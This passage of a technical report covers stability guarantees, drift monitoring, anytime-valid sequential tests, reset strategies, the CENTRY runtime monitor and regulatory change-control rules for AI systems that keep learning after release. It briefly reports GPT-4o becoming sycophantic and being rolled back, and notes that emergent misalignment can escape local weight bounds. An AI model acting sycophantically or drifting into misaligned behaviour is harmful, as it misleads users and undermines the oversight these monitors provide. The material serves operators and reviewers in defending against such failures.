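Faster computers will raise these numbers slowly. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so computer scientists expect every exact method to take exponential time on the hardest cases. For methods that split boxes, the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Halving a box along each side gives about a thousand smaller boxes in ten dimensions and about a million in twenty. The Lyapunov task in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) concerns a drone that moves in a vertical plane, which is usually described by six variables.

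All these results concern a controller that has stopped learning. If it keeps learning, its weights and biases become part of the state. The two-link arm's controller has 12,930 of them, so a certificate for the arm and its learning rule together would have to cover 12,934 state variables instead of four. Adaptive control avoids the search for a certificate by constructing the Lyapunov function by hand, under the restrictive assumptions described earlier.

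For small machines, the developer can instead treat each update as a new controller and certify it before release. The arm's 53-minute certification would fit within Tab's release cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. Developers can't certify a language model this way, because nobody has written equations for the users it interacts with.

### Networks that stop learning

A model can satisfy every bound on its weights and still fail because it no longer adapts, a problem called loss of plasticity. In the simplest mechanism, the input to a ReLU unit becomes negative for all the data. The unit's output and gradient are then zero, so it contributes nothing, and ordinary gradient updates leave its incoming weights unchanged and within their bounds.

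*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes tests on GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding embeddings. The researchers trained the models on one language after another and periodically tested how well they could learn Vietnamese, which was left out of that training. This ability eventually declined at every model size. The decline began later in larger models, but doubling the size less than doubled the time before it began. The decline also occurred when the mix of languages stayed constant, so sudden changes in the data are not the only cause.

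In the tracking bound, the lag behind a moving optimum is d/(ημ). A model that responds less and less to new data behaves as if μ were shrinking. With η = 0.1 and drift d = 0.01 per update, a fall in μ from 1 to 0.1 increases the lag from 0.1 to 1. A developer who measured μ only at release would still expect a lag of 0.1.

This failure matters least for short horizons. Plasticity declines over long training, so a single day of updates is unlikely to show the failure, and a recommender that its developers fully retrain every night may never reach it. The systems at risk are those that keep updating the same weights across many windows.

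### What each escape gives up

Developers have three main ways to keep a guarantee despite these failures. Local bounds sacrifice the least learning, adapters sacrifice more, and last-layer updates sacrifice the most.

| Escape | What it gives up | What it repairs | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local bounds near the tested weights | Time, since the guarantee may last only a few dozen updates | Step size and growth factors, while the measured curvature holds | Behaviour outside the test set, long episodes |
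| Adapters | Some ability to adapt | The cost of measuring and limiting the changes | Non-convexity, many optima, broad changes in behaviour |
| Last-layer updates | The ability to learn new features | Step size, growth factors, the target, and the size of each change in output | Long episodes, and shifts that need new features |

Local bounds allow every weight to change during learning. The developer measures the curvature around the tested version, proves a bound for that neighbourhood, and repeats the process when the period covered by the bound ends. This approach suits systems that are reset often. It cannot prevent emergent misalignment, because a harmful change to the weights may lie inside the neighbourhood.

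Adapters offer the worst trade-off. Training them takes fewer resources, but the product of two matrices is no easier to analyse than the two-weight policy, since doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the product unchanged. A change in an early layer still passes through every later layer, which loosens interval bounds. The rank-1 results also show that a very small adapter can greatly change behaviour.

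Updating only the last layer limits what the system can learn the most, but it makes most of the theory apply again. With fixed features and a squared-error loss, the loss is exactly quadratic in the weights, and the developer can calculate its curvature from the features. A small penalty on the weights makes the optimum unique. If every feature vector has a length of at most 1, moving an output's weights by 0.1 changes that output by at most 0.1 on any input, tested or not.

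Even then, long episodes remain a problem. In a language model, changing the score of every possible next token by up to 0.1 can change the token probabilities by 5% in total variation, which over 1,000 tokens permits almost any change in the text. Limiting the change to 0.1% per token would require keeping score changes within 0.002, and the bound over 1,000 tokens would still be 63%.

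## Checking the assumptions in operation and deciding when to stop updating

A stability certificate guarantees that the state will stay within its limit if drift, gradient error and the other declared quantities stay within theirs. A proof made before release cannot show that those conditions still hold weeks later, so the operator (whoever runs the deployed system) has to keep checking them. The checks must be fast enough to leave time for a response.

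### What an operator can measure

Some quantities need no estimation. The operator sets the step size, can count updates against the horizon, and can calculate exactly how far the weights have moved from the tested version. Measuring that distance can lengthen a guarantee. In the running example (η = 0.1, μ = 1, e = 0.05, d = 0.01), a model that starts within 0.15 of the optimum could reach a movement limit of 4 after 370 updates. Suppose the operator finds that the model has moved only 0.5 after 134 updates. Repeating the calculation from there covers another 320 updates, instead of the 236 left in the original horizon.

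Drift is harder to measure because nobody observes the optimum directly. The operator can train a separate copy of the model to convergence on recent data, train another later, and divide the distance between the two copies by the number of updates in between. Because the samples are finite, each copy misses the true optimum. If each misses by about 0.05, copies made ten updates apart give the drift with a standard error of 0.007 per update, just small enough to tell 0.03 from 0.01. Copies made five updates apart give a standard error of 0.014, which is too large. The result is also an average, so a single jump of 0.1 in ten updates looks the same as a steady drift of 0.01 per update, although the jump breaks the declared limit.

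Gradient error consists of noise and bias. The operator can estimate the noise by comparing separate batches, but measuring the bias requires a trusted reference, such as cases that experts label without seeing users' ratings. The operator then compares the gradients of the training data and the reference data at the same parameters. If the noise in each batch has a standard deviation of 0.5, estimating the bias to within 0.025 with 95% confidence takes about 1,540 batches, even with a perfect reference.

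The curvature μ also needs rechecking, because if it falls from 1 to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the lasting bound on the distance to the optimum doubles from 0.15 to 0.30.

### A deadline for noticing faster drift

Suppose the specification requires the model to stay within 0.30 of the optimum. The model is at its lasting bound of 0.15 when drift rises from 0.01 to 0.03 per update. Each update now multiplies the distance by at most 0.9 and adds at most 0.035, so after k updates the bound is

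0.35 − 0.2 × 0.9<sup>k</sup>

This is 0.299 after 13 updates and 0.304 after 14. The operator therefore has to detect the change and finish responding before the 14th update. Responding can take much of that time. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o, which is long enough for 12 to 16 updates at the rate Cursor updates Tab.

The gradient itself can give a warning. With strong convexity, the true gradient is at least μ times as long as the distance to the optimum, so a measured gradient g implies

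distance ≤ (‖g‖ + e)/μ

In a one-parameter model with L = μ = 1, the measured gradient cannot exceed 0.20 while the declared limits hold, so a larger value means that some assumption has failed. In the worst case, gradient error makes the measured gradient understate the distance by 0.05, and the measured gradient passes 0.20 at the seventh update, which leaves seven updates to respond.

The check is much weaker if the loss is steep in some directions and shallow in others. For example, with L = 19, a gradient norm as large as 2.9 is consistent with the declared limits. The check also fails if the feedback becomes more biased than the operator assumed, because the model then settles where the biased gradient is zero and the check still passes.

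### Sequential tests

Most live measurements are random, so the operator needs a statistical test, but ordinary tests are not designed for repeated use. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied to fresh data after each of 16 updates, has a 56% chance of at least one false alarm. *Anytime-valid* tests avoid this problem. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes them as measures of evidence that remain valid whenever the operator checks the results or stops.

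An operator can build such a test by betting against the assumption. Suppose the deployed model and a freshly trained copy should disagree on at most 5% of cases while the declared limits hold. The operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and audits randomly chosen cases one at a time. A disagreement triples the stake, and an agreement multiplies it by 0.8947. If the disagreement rate is 5% or less, the stake does not grow on average, which makes it a supermartingale. By the inequality behind the earlier exit bounds, the stake then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. The operator can check after every case and raise an alarm if the stake reaches 100.

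If the disagreement rate rises to 15% as soon as the test begins, the stake typically reaches 100 after about 66 cases. A later rise takes far longer to detect. After 4,000 normal cases, the stake has typically shrunk to about 10<sup>−88</sup>, and recovering from that takes almost 3,000 more cases.

Tests in current research have a milder form of this weakness. Conformal test martingales, a common type, rank each new score among all the earlier ones and bet on the ranks. After a shift, the new scores join the earlier ones and soon look typical. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes a variant that avoids this contamination by comparing every score with a fixed reference dataset, with a penalty to account for the dataset's limited size. In the paper's experiments, the variant's median detection delay was still roughly nine times longer when the shift came after 4,000 normal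 samples.

*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) proves a limit on the delay for another test of this kind. Let ν be the number of normal samples before the shift, Δ the size of the shift in a chosen feature of the data, α the false-alarm probability and β the accepted chance of a late detection. Apart from a constant factor, the delay is at most

ℓ/Δ² + √(νℓ/Δ²), where ℓ = log(e(ν + 1)/(αβ|Δ|))

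In this formula only, e is the constant 2.718…. With α = β = 1% and Δ = 0.2, the limit for a shift after 4,000 samples is about 6.5 times the limit for an immediate shift, and after 16,000 samples it is about 12 times as large as for an immediate shift. The theorem also requires a reference sample whose size grows in proportion to ℓ/Δ², so small shifts need a lot of reference data.

A finite horizon makes late shifts easier to detect. If the operator will audit at most 10,000 cases in a window, they can divide the stake of 1 into 10,000 equal shares and start betting one share with each new case. The share first bet at the moment of the shift has had no earlier losses. It must grow a millionfold for the total to reach 100, which typically takes about 197 cases no matter when the shift occurs. To raise the alarm within seven updates, the operator would need to audit about 28 cases per update.

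These methods usually test whether the data have changed at all, but a certificate for a learning system allows some drift. Such a test would eventually raise an alarm even if drift stayed at the permitted 0.01. The disagreement test avoids this because it checks whether the declared limit has been exceeded. Some shifts are also harmless, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* points to methods that respond only to shifts that reduce performance. Those methods need some evidence of the correct answers, which can arrive too late to meet a deadline of a few updates.

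### Choosing a response

Stopping the updates is not always the safest response to an alarm. Suppose drift rises to 0.03 right after the safety tests and the alarm sounds after the seventh update, when the model may be 0.254 from the optimum. The table compares five responses, assuming the faster drift continues.

| Response | Distance to the optimum | Distance from the tested version |
|---|---|---|
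| Continue unchanged | Can exceed 0.30 at update 14 | Can keep growing |
| Freeze the weights | Can exceed 0.30 by the time update 9 would have happened | Stays the same |
| Raise η to 0.2 | Bound falls towards 0.20 | Can keep growing |
| Restore the tested version | Can be 0.36 immediately | Zero |
| Retrain fully on current data | Falls to at most 0.05, then can exceed 0.30 after 18 more updates | A new version, which needs its own tests |

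Freezing the system lets its distance from the optimum grow as fast as the optimum moves. In this example, updating gives a better worst-case bound than freezing whenever that distance is above e/μ, or 0.05. Restoring the tested version can be even worse than freezing, because the optimum may have moved by 0.21 since the tests. Raising the step size works if L is at most 9, but it also increases the effect of random noise.

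Restoring an earlier version can be the better response if the specification concerns behaviour that tests confirmed before release. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, restoring the earlier version was reasonable even if that version fitted recent user ratings less well. Restoring is also reasonable when the operator suspects biased feedback, since further updates would then move the model towards the wrong target. A certificate should therefore specify the response to each alarm in advance. Restoring a version requires its saved weights and optimiser state, such as the velocity in a momentum method.

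If no alarm sounds before the horizon ends, the operator can extend the guarantee after checking that the model meets the starting condition for a new window and that the declared limits still fit recent data. The operator can renew the tracking bound of 0.15 this way, but a limit on how far the model can move from the tested version eventually requires new tests or a reset.

### What experiments show about regular resets

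In test-time adaptation, a model updates itself on unlabelled data as it makes predictions. Without correct answers to learn from, many methods train the model to be more confident in its own predictions, including the wrong ones. *RDumb* (2023) compared such methods on long streams of images with continually changing corruptions. All but one eventually performed worse than a model that never adapted. Resetting the model to its original weights at regular intervals worked at least as well as the more elaborate methods.

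Resets limit the build-up of errors without requiring any knowledge of μ, L or e. The experiment suited resets because the corruptions changed but the objects to recognise did not, so the original model remained a sensible starting point. In the running example, with drift of 0.01, the original version can be 0.35 from the optimum after 20 updates and 0.75 after 60. Each successive reset to that version could therefore set the system back further, and a freshly trained version would be a better starting point.

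*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) later found such setbacks in practice, with significant drops in accuracy immediately after each RDumb reset. It also notes that no fixed reset interval is likely to suit every case, so the interval is one more setting to tune. Its experiments covered other kinds of shift and newer methods, including ones in which a slowly changing "teacher" copy guides the model. Its alternative, IT, performed comparably without tuning.

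Resets are therefore most useful when errors accumulate faster than the original model goes out of date. An operator can choose the reset interval by testing on recorded data, but should also keep an alarm, because a sudden shift can come just after a reset.

### CENTRY

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitor that works without access to the model's weights. It predicts each interaction between an AI system and its surroundings, then compares the prediction with what happens. It uses the differences to infer separate risk ratings for the system's datasets, hardware and model. A high rating triggers an intervention, such as disabling an unreliable source of documents, limiting computing power or requiring human approval.

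The monitor's finite-horizon guarantee covers all three risks for T steps. The monitor estimates the probability that each risk exceeds its permitted level at each step, and the guarantee divides an overall failure budget among these 3T estimates. With a budget of 5% and T = 134, an equal division allows 0.012% for each, including any error in the estimate. Direct testing would need about 24,000 independent trials with no violations to show, with 95% confidence, that a violation is that rare. For T = 16, it would need about 2,900. Someone would also have to establish the true risk in each trial, because the monitor cannot observe it.

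Banerjee and Raju also prove that the monitor's policy for choosing interventions has low regret under certain conditions, but warn that neither low regret nor good prediction implies that the interventions work. If no available intervention reduces the risk, even the best fixed policy fails, and a monitor that matches it has no regret while harm continues. A monitor can also predict an accident accurately without being able to prevent it.

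Their theorem on risk reduction therefore treats effectiveness as a separate assumption. Suppose one risk is above its limit and a successful intervention lowers it by 0.1 on average. If the intervention fails, each of the three risks can rise by 0.05. To guarantee that the total does not rise on average, an intervention must succeed with probability p, where

0.1p ≥ 0.15(1 − p)

so p must be at least 60%. The operator can estimate p from controlled trials or from monitoring data.

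The theorem on detection delay assumes that the monitor is given the new behaviour of the hidden risk as soon as it changes and uses the correct value from then on. The bound therefore covers only the time the estimated risk takes to cross the alarm threshold, not the time needed to discover an unknown change, which the sequential tests address.

Banerjee and Raju have not yet tested CENTRY experimentally. They illustrate it with an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. The monitor's predicted rate of overconfident answers without sources is only 4%, so one such answer triggers an investigation. The dataset's risk rating is 0.977, above its threshold of 0.3, so the monitor restricts the assistant to approved sources. The predicted rating then falls to 0.02, but only because Banerjee and Raju assume that the restriction works. They state that all the numbers are illustrative.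 For now, CENTRY's main practical value is its explicit list of assumptions that an operator would have to test.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators face a related problem when they approve a product that will change later. In the United States, the main tool for medical devices is the predetermined change control plan. The FDA issued the current version of its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. In the earlier version, the agency recommended that a plan describe the planned modifications, set out the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and assess their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

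Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Other changes may still need a new application. The FDA's guidance creates no legally enforceable duties, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, which explains the rule, adds that the initial assessment must have covered the changes.

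Article 15(4) of the Act also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and changed these dates. The main requirements for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for products under the laws listed in Annex I, which include medical devices. The amendment leaves the exception for learning systems in Article 43(4) unchanged. It also creates a separate category for "AI systems that learn from their environment" in the list that defines which systems an assessment body may examine.

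Systems on the market before those dates must meet the requirements only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amended article does not define a significant change, so it is unclear whether months of gradual learning could count as one.

A developer cannot list every future set of weights in advance, but can declare in the plan the update rule, the permitted region, the limits on drift and gradient error, and the horizon. A bounded-horizon certificate would supply much of this information. The response to each alarm also belongs in the plan. If the plan had fixed the step size at 0.1 and an operator doubled it in response to faster drift, the change would fall outside what the regulator had assessed.

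The FDA's recommended parts do not include a stability proof, Article 43(4) does not require one, and a proof would not replace evidence that the product is safe. Most of the systems discussed earlier fall outside these rules. An insulin pump is a medical device, but a coding assistant or video recommender would not normally count as high-risk under the AI Act.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can use the following questions to judge any claimed guarantee:

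1. **What harm does the guarantee rule out?** A bound on weights or tracking error needs a demonstrated link to the behaviour in the specification.
2. **What is the bound at the settings in use?** The reviewer should ask for a number, because a correct bound can be vacuous, as it was for the drone with an adaptive transformer.
3. **Where did each declared limit come from?** A limit taken from last month's data needs a margin and an expiry date. One chosen to make the proof work needs independent evidence.
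4. **Does the model influence its own data?** If so, a limit measured before release may not hold once users respond to the model.
5. **Which failures would the monitor miss?** Comparing batches from the same feedback cannot reveal a bias they share, and a random sample can miss rare but dangerous inputs.
6. **Can the operator detect a failure and respond in time?** In the running example, the total must be less than 14 updates. The reviewer should ask for the slowest detection and rollback times in drills, as well as the average.
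7. **What happens when the horizon ends?** The next window needs a valid starting point and its own share of the failure budget. If the answer is to carry on unless something looks wrong, the guarantee has no real horizon.
8. **Which changes cancel the guarantee?** A new reward, optimiser, step size or data source can each invalidate the proof, so someone must have the authority to stop updates until a new analysis is ready.
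9. **Has anyone tested the whole procedure with a deliberate fault?** The operator can feed biased ratings or faster drift to an isolated copy of the system, then check that the alarm sounds, that the planned response works, and that the restored version passes its original tests.
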